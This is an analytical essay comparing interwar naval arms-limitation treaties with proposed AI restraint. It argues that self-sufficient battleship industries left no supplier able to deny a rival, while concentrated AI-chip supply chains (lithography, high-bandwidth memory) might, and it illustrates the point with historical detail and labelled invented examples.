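# Why self-sufficient naval arms industries left no power to deny a rival, and how AI chips differ

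## The naval treaties, the parts of a battleship and the making of an AI chip

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their battleships, then the main measure of a country's strength at sea. Two later treaties, signed in London, continued the system, but its central limits lapsed at the end of 1936. These treaties can be compared with the newer idea of AI restraint, meaning an agreed limit, slowdown or pause in developing the most capable AI systems.

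A party to any such agreement may stop keeping it. The other parties can respond by withholding something that it needs and cannot get elsewhere. Between the wars this remedy seems to have been unavailable, because each of the large navies got its armour, guns and hulls from industry at home. Advanced AI chips seem to differ, because a few firms in the United States and allied countries carry out the hardest steps in making them, and those countries' governments already refuse China many of the supplies involved. Whether that difference would make AI restraint enforceable is disputed.

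### What the treaties limited

The Washington Treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official British text, defines a new capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre (the width of the bore). Displacement is in effect the weight of the ship. The parties measured it with crew, ammunition and stores on board but without fuel, so that a navy with long distances to cover was not penalised for carrying more fuel.

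No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. Each party also accepted a limit on the total tonnage of its capital ships, to apply once new ships had replaced the old.

| Party | Ceiling in tons | Ships of 35,000 tons that fit under it | Older capital ships it could keep at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 22 |
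| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 10 |

The treaty is often remembered for the 5:5:3 ratio of its American, British and Japanese ceilings, and modern accounts tend to round the tonnages to match. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) and *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) both give 500,000 tons for the two larger navies and 300,000 for Japan. The table gives the treaty's own figures, which are higher.

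The treaty also imposed a building holiday. With a few exceptions, no party could lay the keel of a capital ship (the first formal step in building one) until 12 November 1931, ten years after the conference opened. Britain could build two new ships immediately, the United States could finish two that it had under way, and France and Italy could each start replacements in 1927 and 1929. The holiday stopped work on ships already under construction as well as planned ones. The scrapping lists include thirteen unfinished American ships, six unfinished Japanese ships, and four that Britain was building or had planned. The United States and Japan each converted two of these hulls into aircraft carriers.

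The replacement tables also give some idea of how fast a party could have cheated. The American ships due to be started in 1931 were due for completion in 1934, and the later entries also allow three years to build a battleship. A party that wanted to leave openly could do so on two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936.

The London treaty of 1930 (reproduced on the naval reference site NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) extended the holiday to the end of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy, and capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the United States, France and Britain with its dominions signed the London treaty of 1936 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). It set no ceilings on total tonnage but kept the 35,000-ton limit per ship. It also cut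 the gun limit to 14 inches, with a return to 16 if any Washington power stayed out, and required each party to give the others four months' notice before laying a keel.

The Washington Treaty's rules on supply covered only finished warships. A party could not let its yards build an oversized warship for a country outside the treaty, had to tell the other parties about any warship contract with such a country, and could not sell or give its own warships to a foreign navy. No article restricted trade in armour plate, heavy guns or the machinery that worked them, and none provided for cutting off supplies to a party that broke the limits.

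### What goes into a capital ship

The scrapping rules give a rough list of the parts that make a hull into a battleship. Before a yard broke up or sank a ship, it had to make her incapable of fighting. The parts to be removed, as listed in the text published by His Majesty's Stationery Office, include the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the machinery for working the mountings, the instruments for directing fire, and either the side armour or the main engines. Merchant ships also used turbines and boilers, but the armour, heavy guns and gun mountings required an industry with few other customers. The hull needed an unusually large yard.

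Armour keeps shells out of a battleship's vital spaces. Gene Slover's US Navy Pages, a website that reproduces an American naval gunnery textbook, describes the armour-maker's task as combining a very hard face with a very tough back. This is difficult because the treatment that hardens steel also makes it brittle. In a battleship's side armour, the hardening usually reached about 30 per cent of the way through the plate, according to *Armor Part 2*, a post on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing. The hard layer damaged the shell and the softer steel behind it held together under the blow, whereas a plate hardened all the way through would probably have cracked. Only specialised works could make this kind of plate, called face-hardened armour.

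A country without such works had to make do with inferior parts. During the American Civil War, designers knew from experiments that solid iron plate resisted shot better than layers of thin plate, but they still armoured their ships with layers because the iron industry could not produce the heavy forgings needed for solid plate.

A battleship's heavy gun is a steel tube that must withstand the explosion of its charge many times without bursting or losing accuracy. The 16-inch guns on the last American battleships fired shells of up to 2,700 pounds more than 24 miles. Each gun's bore was about 67 feet long, or 50 times its width. To make one, a factory needed forgings of that length and machine tools that could bore them straight from end to end.

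The gun mounting carries, loads and aims the guns. Only the turret is visible from outside. Gene Slover's US Navy Pages' *Turret Installations* describes it as an armoured structure that turns on rollers while the guns inside it rise and fall independently. Most of the machinery is below the turret, and in the American *Iowa* class of the 1940s the whole installation ran through six deck levels. At the bottom, sailors passed bags of powder from the magazines through flameproof openings and loaded them into hoists. On two levels above them, other crews sent up the shells. Higher still, electric and hydraulic machinery turned the turret and elevated the guns in response to orders from fire control. The machinery had to move hundreds of tons smoothly and stop on a precise bearing. Without mountings, a navy could not have used finished guns at sea.

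A battleship's hull carried the weight of the rest of the ship and kept it afloat when it was damaged. Shipyards built the hull on a slipway, a sloping berth from which it slid into the water once it could float. To build several battleships at a time, a country needed several slipways long and strong enough to hold them.

### The stages of making an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the work of a modern AI system. Developers link thousands of these chips, and far more in the largest installations, to train a system and then run it. The resulting computing capacity is usually called "compute".

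Making an AI chip begins with design. Engineers decide how the processor will work and how its transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the calculations, will connect. One chip has many billions of transistors, too many to place by hand, so engineers rely on design software. The software turns a written description of the logic into a physical layout and checks it for faults before a factory makes the chip.

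Lithography then prints the layout onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer. A machine shrinks the image of each layer and projects it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines.

Fabrication is the longer process that includes lithography, the printing of the pattern. The factory also etches away material where the pattern shows, lays down new films and alters the silicon's electrical properties, repeating the cycle through hundreds of steps that take months in all. Although lithography happens inside the factory, it makes sense to list it separately because the factory buys the machines from another company, which may refuse to sell. Advanced fabrication means doing this work at the smallest feature sizes, which very few firms do at scale.

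Memory holds the numbers that the processor is working on. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips connected vertically so that data can move in and out through thousands of channels at once. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. Packaging, the last stage, joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very dense wiring to make the module that goes into a server.

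The effect of a refusal to sell depends on the stage of production. A factory that already owns a lithography machine can keep using it, at least while spare parts and servicing last, so a refusal to sell more machines mainly holds back growth. But every new processor needs its own stacks of memory, so a refusal to sell memory could interrupt current production.

The naval treaties limited battleships, while AI restraint would limit the development of AI systems. Chips are an input to that development, so their naval counterparts are battleship parts such as armour plate and gun mountings. The fair comparison is between the supply of chips and the supply of those parts.

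### The argument, step by step

A bloc here means a group of states that grant or refuse supplies together. The argument being examined is as follows.

1. A state or bloc can deny a rival a capability only if the rival depends on it for something that the rival can neither make nor buy elsewhere in time.
2. The naval powers of the 1920s and 1930s did not depend on one another for armour, guns or hulls.
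3. So no power or bloc could enforce the naval limits by refusing supplies.
4. The makers of advanced AI chips depend on stages of production that one bloc, the United States and its allies, holds.
5. So that bloc might be able to enforce limits on AI by refusing supplies.

Each step will face a test against the cases that look worst for it, and they are vulnerable in different places.

Denial requires a dependent rival almost by definition. It is harder to judge whether the rival could make the product itself in time. Almost any industrial country can learn to make almost anything if it has long enough, so dependence is always a matter of how long the rival would need. A refusal that delays a rival by two years may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what happens in those two years.

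The claim about naval self-sufficiency is historical, so counter-examples could weaken it. If even one navy needed foreign armour or mountings and went without ships because a supplier refused to sell them, that would show that refusal could work. The claim also covers only the parts of the ship, not fuel or raw materials, although an oil-fired battleship cannot sail without oil.

Self-sufficiency also does not mean equality. Costlow argues that American shipbuilding capacity did much to bring Japan and Britain to an agreement, and quotes the advice that senior naval officials in Tokyo sent to their delegate when he asked about accepting the lower ratio: "It is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically." The officials were not afraid that someone would stop Japan from building battleships. They expected Japan to build them and still fall further behind. A country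 can put pressure on a rival, perhaps strong pressure, by out-building it, without controlling what the rival can make. Nobody could enforce the naval limits by denying a rival the means to build, but that does not tell us how strong this other pressure was, or mean that nothing enforced the limits.

The claim about chips describes the industry at a particular moment, and the refusals give China a reason to change it by replacing foreign supplies with home production (domestic substitution). Even if the bloc fully controlled every stage, the last step would still need the word "might". Control over supply gives the bloc a way to stop a rival from building up compute, but it gives the rival no matching way to stop the bloc, and an agreement that binds both sides has to deal with a breach by either.

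## What denial leverage is and when a supplier has it

Denial leverage is the power of a state or bloc to keep a rival from a capability by withholding something the rival can neither make nor buy elsewhere in time. A claim that a country has this leverage needs to specify the rival, the capability, the thing withheld and the period, because changing any of them can change the answer. For example, a foreign maker of gun mountings might be able to delay a small navy's battleship by five years but unable to delay a large navy's by a month.

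Governments more often face this problem as buyers worried about foreign parts in their own weapons. GAO's *Industrial Base*, a 1994 report by US congressional auditors, divides the risk into how critical an item is to a security objective and how likely the country is to lose access to it. A state that hopes to deny an item to a rival needs both to be high for that rival. Cutting off a rival's coffee would not stop its weapons programmes. Even if every weapon needs a certain part, a supplier has no power to deny it when dozens of countries sell it.

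### Denial and other kinds of pressure

A state can deny a rival battleships if the rival buys its armour plate abroad, the state can stop everyone from selling it plate, and the rival cannot learn to make its own in time.

The state could also buy up so much plate that the price doubles, but a rival willing to pay could still build. In practice, refusing to sell and raising the price overlap, because smugglers often get around a refusal and charge more to cover their risk. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the rival could get the plate at any price.

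Or the state could stop buying the rival's silk until the rival stops building ships. The rival would still have everything it needs to build them and would have to decide whether they are worth the lost trade. Any valuable trade can be used for this kind of punishment, even one unrelated to ships, but punishment fails against a government that is prepared to bear the loss. Denial can work against such a government because it does not depend on changing anyone's mind.

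Out-building, which Japan's naval officials feared in 1922, leaves the rival's yards alone and makes their output count for less.

Observation does even less to the rival directly. A state that counts a rival's keels gets a warning and may act on it, but counting doesn't stop the rival from building ships. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, call the advantage of being able to watch a rival's dealings the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. They found that a state can have this advantage without the power to deny. The United States collected huge amounts of foreign internet traffic because so much of it ran through American companies and cables, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering those companies to cut other states off.

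"Weaponized interdependence" covers more than denial. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others. A threat to inflict pain can give that advantage even if the victim would keep all its weapons. A state that only wants to stop a rival's programme may refuse supplies without offering a bargain.

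### Dependence in trade

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how trade gives one state power over another. Hirschman distinguished two effects. Through the supply effect, trade brings in goods that make a country stronger in war. Through the influence effect, trade makes the country's partners dependent on it, so it can pressure them by threatening to stop trading. This influence is greater the more a partner gains from the trade and the harder the trade would be for it to replace.

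His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's trade. Ending that trade would therefore have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany.

Denial leverage also depends on how hard a supply is to replace. Much of the influence Hirschman describes, though, is closer to punishment. Germany could have ruined Bulgarian farmers by no longer buying their crops, but this alone would not have kept Bulgaria from having any particular weapon.

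One objection to Hirschman, from bargaining theory, is that a strong trading partner may already have used its strength to get good prices. If so, it can win a political concession only by offering better terms of trade. (Germany did pay its eastern suppliers more than world prices, although Hirschman denied that such subsidies were necessary for influence.) The objection is weaker against plain denial, where the supplier asks for nothing. It applies again when a supplier threatens to refuse sales in order to enforce an agreement, because the supplier must then value the rival's compliance more than the sales it would lose.

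Hirschman later criticised his own book. In *Beyond asymmetry* (online 2009), an essay he wrote in the 1970s, he faulted it for describing unequal dependence without looking for forces that might undo it. One such force is attention, because the dependent country thinks constantly about its dependence and works to escape it, while the dominant country has many other interests. An importer under threat may therefore put more effort into replacing a supply than the supplier puts into keeping control of it.

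Economists have recently tried to measure the influence that Hirschman described. *When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a working paper in which Ernest Liu of Princeton and David Yang of Harvard estimate how much power each country can get by threatening to disrupt trade. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, and that the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. The United States could still have a strong position in chips, because denial leverage depends on the specific product. A country that is easy to replace in most of its trade can be impossible to replace as the supplier of one machine.

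### Few suppliers, acting together

Denial works only when there are few sellers, because a rival refused by one will look for another. Oil usually has too many. Farrell and Newman describe the international oil market as too diversified and liquid to have a single point of control. A buyer that one producer turns away can normally go to another, or to a trader who does not care where the cargo ends up. A country that depends heavily on one producer may find it harder to replace that supply.

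Theodore Moran, a professor of international business diplomacy at Georgetown University, proposed a rule of thumb in 1990 for judging American dependence on foreign defence suppliers. Under his "4/4/50" rule, a country is vulnerable when four or fewer foreign firms, or four or fewer foreign countries, control 50 per cent or more of the supply. If supply was less concentrated than that, Moran reasoned, the suppliers would find it too hard to collude. He cared more about concentration than nationality, so he preferred many foreign suppliers to a few domestic ones.

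Moran meant the rule as a first screen for a cautious buyer, and it makes sense for that purpose. A state that hopes to deny a rival needs a much higher threshold. Suppose four allied countries make 60 per cent of the world's armour plate and all refuse to sell to a rival. The remaining 40 per cent may be several times what the rival needs, and the rival can outbid other customers for it. Suppliers with half the market might be able to push up the price, but they would need nearly all of it to deny the rival armour plate.

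Whether a supplier has denial leverage also depends on how the market is defined. Many firms in many countries make semiconductors, but only one firm makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. An analyst who applied the rule to semiconductors as a whole could miss this chokepoint, a stage of production with so few suppliers that their refusal to sell stops or sharply cuts the output of everyone who depends on them.

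Even when there are only a few suppliers, they have to act together to deny a buyer. Farrell and Newman's theory centres on hubs, the points through which most of a network's traffic passes. Their "chokepoint effect" is a state's ability to limit or penalise others' use of a hub. To exploit it, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can order firms to comply. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to coordinate.

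Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but Europe's financial regulation is fragmented, and the European Union has been able to control SWIFT only when its member states, prodded by the United States, agreed unanimously on formal sanctions. A bloc that needs unanimity may therefore be unable to use a chokepoint in its own territory.

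Even when governments agree on export rules, firms may break them. During the Cold War, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke such rules by selling the Soviet Union milling machinery that helped it make quieter submarine propellers.

Farrell and Newman expect hubs to last. New users join the network that everyone else already uses, and the largest operators learn fastest and have the lowest costs, so a hub's strong position reinforces itself. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had predicted the opposite, that networks would have several hubs and that others would narrow the gaps between the strong and the weak.

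Chipmaking is concentrated because of scale and accumulated know-how, which are very hard to copy, but a country willing to accept worse and more expensive chips can start making them without persuading anyone else to switch. A chip factory is useful to its owner even if nobody else uses it, whereas a rival to SWIFT is almost useless to a bank until other banks join. Farrell and Newman study financial messaging and the internet in detail but mention supply chains only briefly, so their evidence that hubs endure applies only partly to chips.

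### Substitutes, resale and stocks

Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the infrastructure that carried the world's commercial messages, including the undersea telegraph cables, and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded by developing wireless. When Britain cut the German cables in August 1914, a transmitter at Nauen, near Berlin, could still reach the United States. Wireless was worse than cable because anyone with a receiver could listen in. But a substitute only has to be good enough for the purpose, and Germany had started work on this one before the cables were cut.

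Whether a substitute arrives "in time" depends on what the supplier is trying to prevent. With AI restraint, the relevant period is the response window, which is the time a state has to act after a breach starts and before it becomes decisive.

Suppliers also need some control over what their customers do with the goods. Early in the First World War, goods that Britain blocked from German ports still reached Germany through neutral neighbours such as the Netherlands and Denmark. Britain had to get guarantees against re-export from the neutrals' importers, and later to ration what the neutrals themselves could buy. This control is easier with a few large machines than with goods that fit in a suitcase. The maker of a machine that needs regular servicing will probably learn where it has gone.

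Stocks let a customer withstand a refusal for longer. British coal miners are a clear, though domestic, example because they refused the same customer more than once. Their strike in 1972 led to power cuts within weeks, and they struck again in February 1974. By their next national strike, in 1984, the government and the electricity board had built up large reserves of coal. These reserves, along with extra oil and coal from pits that stayed open, kept the power stations running through a strike of almost a year. A supplier that announces a refusal in advance, or tightens it by stages, also gives its rival a reason to stockpile.

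### A formula for the effect of a refusal

A simple formula shows how these conditions fit together. It assumes fixed proportions, meaning that each finished unit needs a set amount of every input and that extra supplies of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A fourth gun mounting does not help a ship that has no armour. Under this assumption,

Q = the smallest, over all inputs i, of (Hᵢ + Pᵢ + Sᵢ) / nᵢ

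Q is the number of finished units, such as battleships or AI chips, that the rival can make in a given period. The subscript i identifies each input. Hᵢ is the amount of that input the rival makes at home during the period, Pᵢ is the amount it buys abroad, and Sᵢ is the stock it holds at the start. Each finished unit needs nᵢ of the input. Dividing the rival's total supply of an input by nᵢ gives the number of units that supply is enough for, and Q is the lowest such number across all the inputs.

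A refusal cuts Pᵢ, but it reduces output only if input i is already the scarcest or becomes the scarcest once the purchases stop.

Take a naval rival over four years. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Part | Needed per ship | Made at home | Bought abroad | In stock | Enough for | Enough for, if purchases stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armour (tons) | 12,000 | 50,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 4.7 ships | 4.2 ships |
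| Heavy guns | 9 | 40 | 0 | 5 | 5 ships | 5 ships |
| Gun mountings | 3 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 4 ships | 4 ships |
| Hulls | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 ships | 5 ships |

The rival has mountings for only four ships, so it can build only four. It imports armour, perhaps because foreign plate is cheaper, but if the foreign suppliers refused to sell, it would still have enough armour for all four. The suppliers therefore have no leverage over how many ships it builds, though an observer who looked only at trade might infer leverage from the 6,000 tons of imported plate.

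Take a chip maker over one year, again with invented numbers. Each finished AI chip needs one processor, six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and one place on a packaging line.

| Input | Needed per chip | Made at home | Bought abroad | In stock | Enough for | Enough for, if purchases stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 chips | 1,200,000 chips |
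| Memory stacks | 6 | 600,000 | 4,800,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| Packaging | 1 | 1,500,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,500,000 chips | 1,500,000 chips |

The refusal cuts the number of chips the chip maker can finish by 80 per cent, from a million to 200,000. The company still makes as many processors as before, so counting them would not reveal the drop.

Suppose, in the same example, that a fifth of the foreign memory still gets through, either by smuggling or because one supplier keeps selling. The chip maker then has 2,160,000 stacks, enough to finish 360,000 chips. A refusal that blocks 80 per cent of the foreign memory therefore allows nearly twice the output that a complete refusal would.

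Fixed proportions are only an approximation. Engineers facing a memory shortage could design a chip with three stacks instead of six, lowering nᵢ in the formula. The same memory would then supply twice as many chips, but each would be slower. Counting finished units would overstate the rival's gain, so the useful measure would be the total work the chips can do.

### How the leverage shrinks over time

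The one-year example assumes that home production stays constant. But a government that has just lost its foreign supply of memory chips will presumably pay to expand domestic production, and the refusal gives its manufacturers a guaranteed market. Farrell and Newman point to the 2018 American decision to cut the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE off from its suppliers, which seems to have led the Chinese government to rethink its reliance on foreign chips in general.

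Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chip maker's home production of memory doubles every year after the refusal. Without the refusal, home production would have stayed at 600,000 stacks and imports would have continued. The stock of memory runs out in the first year. The chip maker keeps making processors at the old rate and stores the ones it cannot use.

| Year | Home-made memory stacks | Chips finished under refusal | Chips finished without refusal | Total shortfall so far |
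|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 80% |
| 2 | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 900,000 | 79% |
| 3 | 2,400,000 | 400,000 | 900,000 | 71% |
| 4 | 4,800,000 | 800,000 | 900,000 | 57% |
| 5 | 9,600,000 | 1,500,000 | 900,000 | 33% |

For two years the refusal works about as well as the supplier could hope. By the fourth year the chip maker's annual output has almost recovered, and in the fifth it finishes more chips than it would have without the refusal. By then it has plenty of memory and a backlog of stored processors, and packaging is the scarcest input. Some of those processors would be several years old, so the number of chips overstates the recovery. Still, the supplier has lost a customer and helped to create a competitor.

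The result depends heavily on how fast home production grows. If it rises by 600,000 stacks a year instead of doubling, the chip maker finishes only 500,000 chips in the fifth year, and its total shortfall over the five years is 65 per cent instead of 33. Much of the disagreement about denial is over this growth rate, which is hard to estimate beforehand because the rival has never had to expand home production.

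*Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes this point against Farrell and Newman's theory. It treats the chip industry as close to an ideal case for using a chokepoint, but still predicts that the leverage will weaken as the target adapts and evades. It also predicts trouble among the suppliers, because the leading state is tempted to widen the refusal beyond what the chokepoint requires. Its partners then lose more trade and become less willing to enforce any of it. In the formula, home production rises while purchases gradually recover. Farrell and Newman partly agree, since they expect states to leave a network once staying does them more harm than good. The disagreement is mainly about how long that takes.

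A supplier can try to slow the rival's recovery by refusing to sell both memory and the machines that make it. The same formula then applies with memory factories as the finished units and their equipment as the inputs. If the rival can neither make nor buy that equipment, its home production of memory may grow slowly for many years. A bloc that controls several successive stages of production can therefore keep its leverage longer than a bloc that controls one, provided its members keep refusing to sell at every stage.

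## How each naval power made its own armour, guns and hulls

A foreign supplier could stop a navy from building battleships only if the navy's own industry could not make enough armour, heavy guns, gun mountings or hulls. The five Washington powers could each make all four, and so could Germany once it resumed building battleships in the mid-1930s. Britain is the hardest case for this claim because it bought armour from Czechoslovakia shortly before the Second World War. It did so mainly because the parts took a long time to make, and the factories that made them took even longer to build.

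### Making face-hardened plate

According to the US Navy's 1937 gunnery manual, whose account of armour-making Smith reproduces in *Introduction to the Development of Warship Armour*, the steel contained about 3.9 per cent nickel, 2 per cent chromium and 0.35 per cent carbon. Nickel makes the steel tougher, and chromium hardens it without making it as brittle as extra carbon would.

Workers melted the steel in a broad, shallow open-hearth furnace, where flames passed over the metal, and cast it in a mould to form a block called an ingot. The ingot for a single plate of side armour weighed about 200,000 pounds, and the ingot for the plate with the gun openings in a three-gun turret weighed about 425,000 pounds, or 190 tons.

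Cranes carried the hot ingot to a hydraulic press, which squeezed it to about a third of its thickness. One press photographed in the manual could exert a force of 10,000 tons. Workers then cut off the upper middle part of the ingot, where impurities had collected.

Next, workers carburised the plate by holding carbon-rich material against one face and keeping the plate very hot, so that carbon soaked into the surface. This took 10 to 14 days for a large plate. A furnace that held three plates at a time, like one in the photographs, could treat only about 80 to 110 large plates a year, even if it ran without a break. Afterwards the press brought the plate close to its final thickness, and workers heat-treated it, cut it roughly to size and bent it to fit the ship.

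The final hardening was probably the most delicate step. Steel becomes very hard if it cools suddenly from above what the manual calls the critical temperature, but it changes little if it cools from below it. In the method developed by the German firm Krupp, workers bedded the plate in clay or loam with only the carburised face exposed, and heated that face quickly. As the heat travelled inwards, they waited until the front 30 to 40 per cent of the plate had passed the critical temperature, then hurried it out of the furnace and sprayed it with water. The front became hard, while the back, which had never been hot enough to harden, stayed tough. If they waited too long, the hard layer went too deep. They also had to start spraying the back a moment after the front, to limit warping.

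Steelmakers had taken years to learn all this. Several kept trying and failing to make large ingots of nickel-chromium steel before Krupp succeeded in about 1893, and American ships did not get Krupp armour until 1900. The American armour industry was only about ten years old by then. It had begun with help from abroad, since the Carnegie company worked under patents from the French firm Schneider.

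By the 1920s, though, the Krupp method was a generation old and all the established makers used it, so nobody could keep a rival out of armour-making by guarding the method. A newcomer still had to buy presses and furnaces, wait for them, and find people experienced enough to judge when a many-ton plate was ready to come out of the furnace.

### Building up and boring a heavy gun

The steel nearest the bore of a gun takes the greatest strain when it fires, and thickening the barrel helps less than one might expect. For a plain steel tube, engineers calculate the stress at the bore as

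S = p × (k² + 1) / (k² − 1)

S is the stress that tends to split the steel at the bore, p is the gas pressure inside the tube, and k is the tube's outer diameter divided by its bore diameter. If the wall is as thick as the bore is wide, k is 3 and S is 1.25 times p. Doubling the wall's thickness raises k to 5 but only lowers S to about 1.08 times p, and S never falls below p, however thick the wall. The outer steel carries little of the load. When k is 3, the stress at the outside of the tube is only a fifth of the stress at the bore.

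Gunmakers got around this by building heavy guns in layers. They made an inner tube and a steel hoop slightly too small to fit over it, then heated the hoop until it expanded enough to slide on. (A hoop 30 inches across grows by about a seventh of an inch when it gets 400°C hotter.) As the hoop cooled, it gripped the tube and squeezed the steel around the bore. When the gun fired, the gas had to overcome this squeeze before it could stretch the bore. For many years, British makers got a similar effect by winding miles of steel wire tightly around the tube.

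The machines for this work were far larger than most engineering firms had any use for. A lathe had to turn the whole tube while a cutting head on a long bar moved slowly down the middle. If the head drifted off line, it could ruin months of work. Another cutter then made the spiral grooves, called rifling, that spin the shell. For heat treatment, the factory needed a furnace tall enough to hold the tube upright and an oil tank about as deep. It also needed a pit and heavy cranes to fit the hoops.

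Gun mountings needed dedicated pits, where workers assembled and tested the whole rotating structure before taking it apart for delivery. *Planning and Profits* (Miller, 2015), a history of Britain's private naval arms firms, includes these pits among the facilities that had no use in building merchant or passenger ships. A firm without naval orders could build liners on its empty slipways, but it had little other work for its mounting pits or armour furnaces.

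### The makers in each country

The table lists the main makers between the wars. It counts only capital ships started from 1934 to 1938, when the treaty limits broke down.

| Country | Armour | Heavy guns | Gun mountings | Capital-ship hulls | Dated figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sheffield steel firms; Beardmore | Vickers-Armstrongs; Beardmore for some forgings | Vickers-Armstrongs | Vickers-Armstrongs, Cammell Laird, John Brown, Swan Hunter, Fairfield | Armour capacity 60,000 tons a year in 1918, about 3,500 in the late 1920s; 5 ships started |
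| United States | Bethlehem, Carnegie, Midvale | Naval Gun Factory, Washington | Naval Gun Factory, Washington | New York and Philadelphia navy yards | 10,000-ton armour press in use by 1937; 2 ships started |
| Japan | Kure naval arsenal | Kure; Japan Steel Works | Kure | Kure; Mitsubishi at Nagasaki | 2 ships started |
| France | Schneider; Saint-Chamond | Ruelle naval foundry | Saint-Chamond | Brest navy yard; Saint-Nazaire yards | 3 ships started |
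| Italy | Terni | Ansaldo; OTO | Ansaldo; OTO | Ansaldo at Genoa; CRDA at Trieste | 4 ships started |
| Germany after 1935 | Krupp; Dortmund-Hörde | Krupp | Krupp | Wilhelmshaven navy yard; Deutsche Werke at Kiel; Blohm & Voss at Hamburg | 4 ships started |

Miller notes that every large naval power had its own arms industry, and that countries without one usually had small fleets. (The Soviet Union wanted to be an exception and tried to buy battleships abroad.) Miller uses this pattern to explain why British firms could not make up for lost Admiralty orders by exporting. The firms were keen to sell abroad, but the other large navies were not a dependable market.

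Japan's naval industry was already strong by the Washington conference. The battleship *Nagato*, built at Kure and completed in 1920, carried guns of about 16 inches, as large as any then at sea. Japanese yards were also building the six unfinished ships that Japan gave up under the treaty. Japan had learned much of its shipbuilding from Britain. Vickers built the battlecruiser *Kongō* there before the First World War and helped Japanese yards build her sister ships.

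In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with guns of about 18 inches, larger than those of any other battleship. The naval arsenal at Kure built her, and Mitsubishi built her sister *Musashi* at Nagasaki. Only Kure could make the guns and mountings, so the navy had a special ship built to carry them to Nagasaki. A serious fire at Kure could have delayed both battleships, but no foreign government could stop the arsenal from delivering.

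France and Italy each went more than a decade without starting a battleship, then built modern ones with 15-inch guns. Their industries had evidently kept enough skill and equipment to begin again, though neither country built quickly.

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to armoured ships of 10,000 tons, but a 1935 agreement with Britain allowed it a much larger fleet. Although Krupp could supply both armour plate and guns, the first two German battleships of this period, *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, went to sea with 11-inch guns, partly because 15-inch guns and their mountings would have taken too long to make. The delay came from Germany's own factories, not from a foreign refusal to supply Germany.

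Although several of the six countries imported ore, fuel or machine tools, none relied for long on foreign makers for the finished parts of a battleship.

### Differences in plate quality

Some countries made better armour plate than others, though it is hard to say by how much. Navies judged plate by firing shells at it. NavWeaps' *German Armour* describes an American measure, the striking speed at which a standard 8-inch shell would barely pass through a plate. The measure depends on the plate's thickness as well as its steel. For plate of uniform hardness struck head-on, the American formula gives a resistance value about 15 per cent higher when the plate is as thick as the shell is wide than when it is half as thick. Comparing a test of thick German plate with a test of thinner American plate therefore does not show which country made the better steel.

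Armour specialists tend to rate the best British and German face-hardened plate of the 1930s somewhat above American plate, and Japanese plate below all three. These gaps mattered to designers. The US Navy manual that Smith reproduces gives a sense of scale, though it compares armour from different periods, not different countries. According to the manual, 11.9 inches of early Krupp armour stopped about as much as 13 inches of the type before it, and makers had improved Krupp armour by perhaps another 10 per cent by 1937.

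A navy whose plate was 10 per cent worse could make it roughly 10 per cent thicker. On a ship with 10,000 tons of armour, this would add about 1,000 tons. Under a 35,000-ton limit, the designer would have to save that weight elsewhere, perhaps by accepting a lower speed. The battleship would be worse, but a foreign armour-maker could not use its better plate to stop the navy from having one.

### Keeping plants with almost no orders

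The Washington Treaty let each power keep its armour works and gun shops, but the building holiday left them with very little to do.

Before the Washington negotiations, British yards had nearly £12 million of outstanding naval orders, according to Miller. Six months after the treaty was signed, they had £721,000, a fall of 94 per cent. Over the following decade, the only capital ships they started were the two that the treaty allowed, *Nelson* and *Rodney*.

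Armour-making shrank even more. At the end of 1918, five British firms could make 60,000 tons of armour a year. After the treaty only three stayed in the business, with a combined capacity of about 3,500 tons, just enough for the cruisers and other ships Britain was still building. These figures come from Postan's official history, *British War Production* (1952), whose chapter on early rearmament is available online as ibiblio's *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*.

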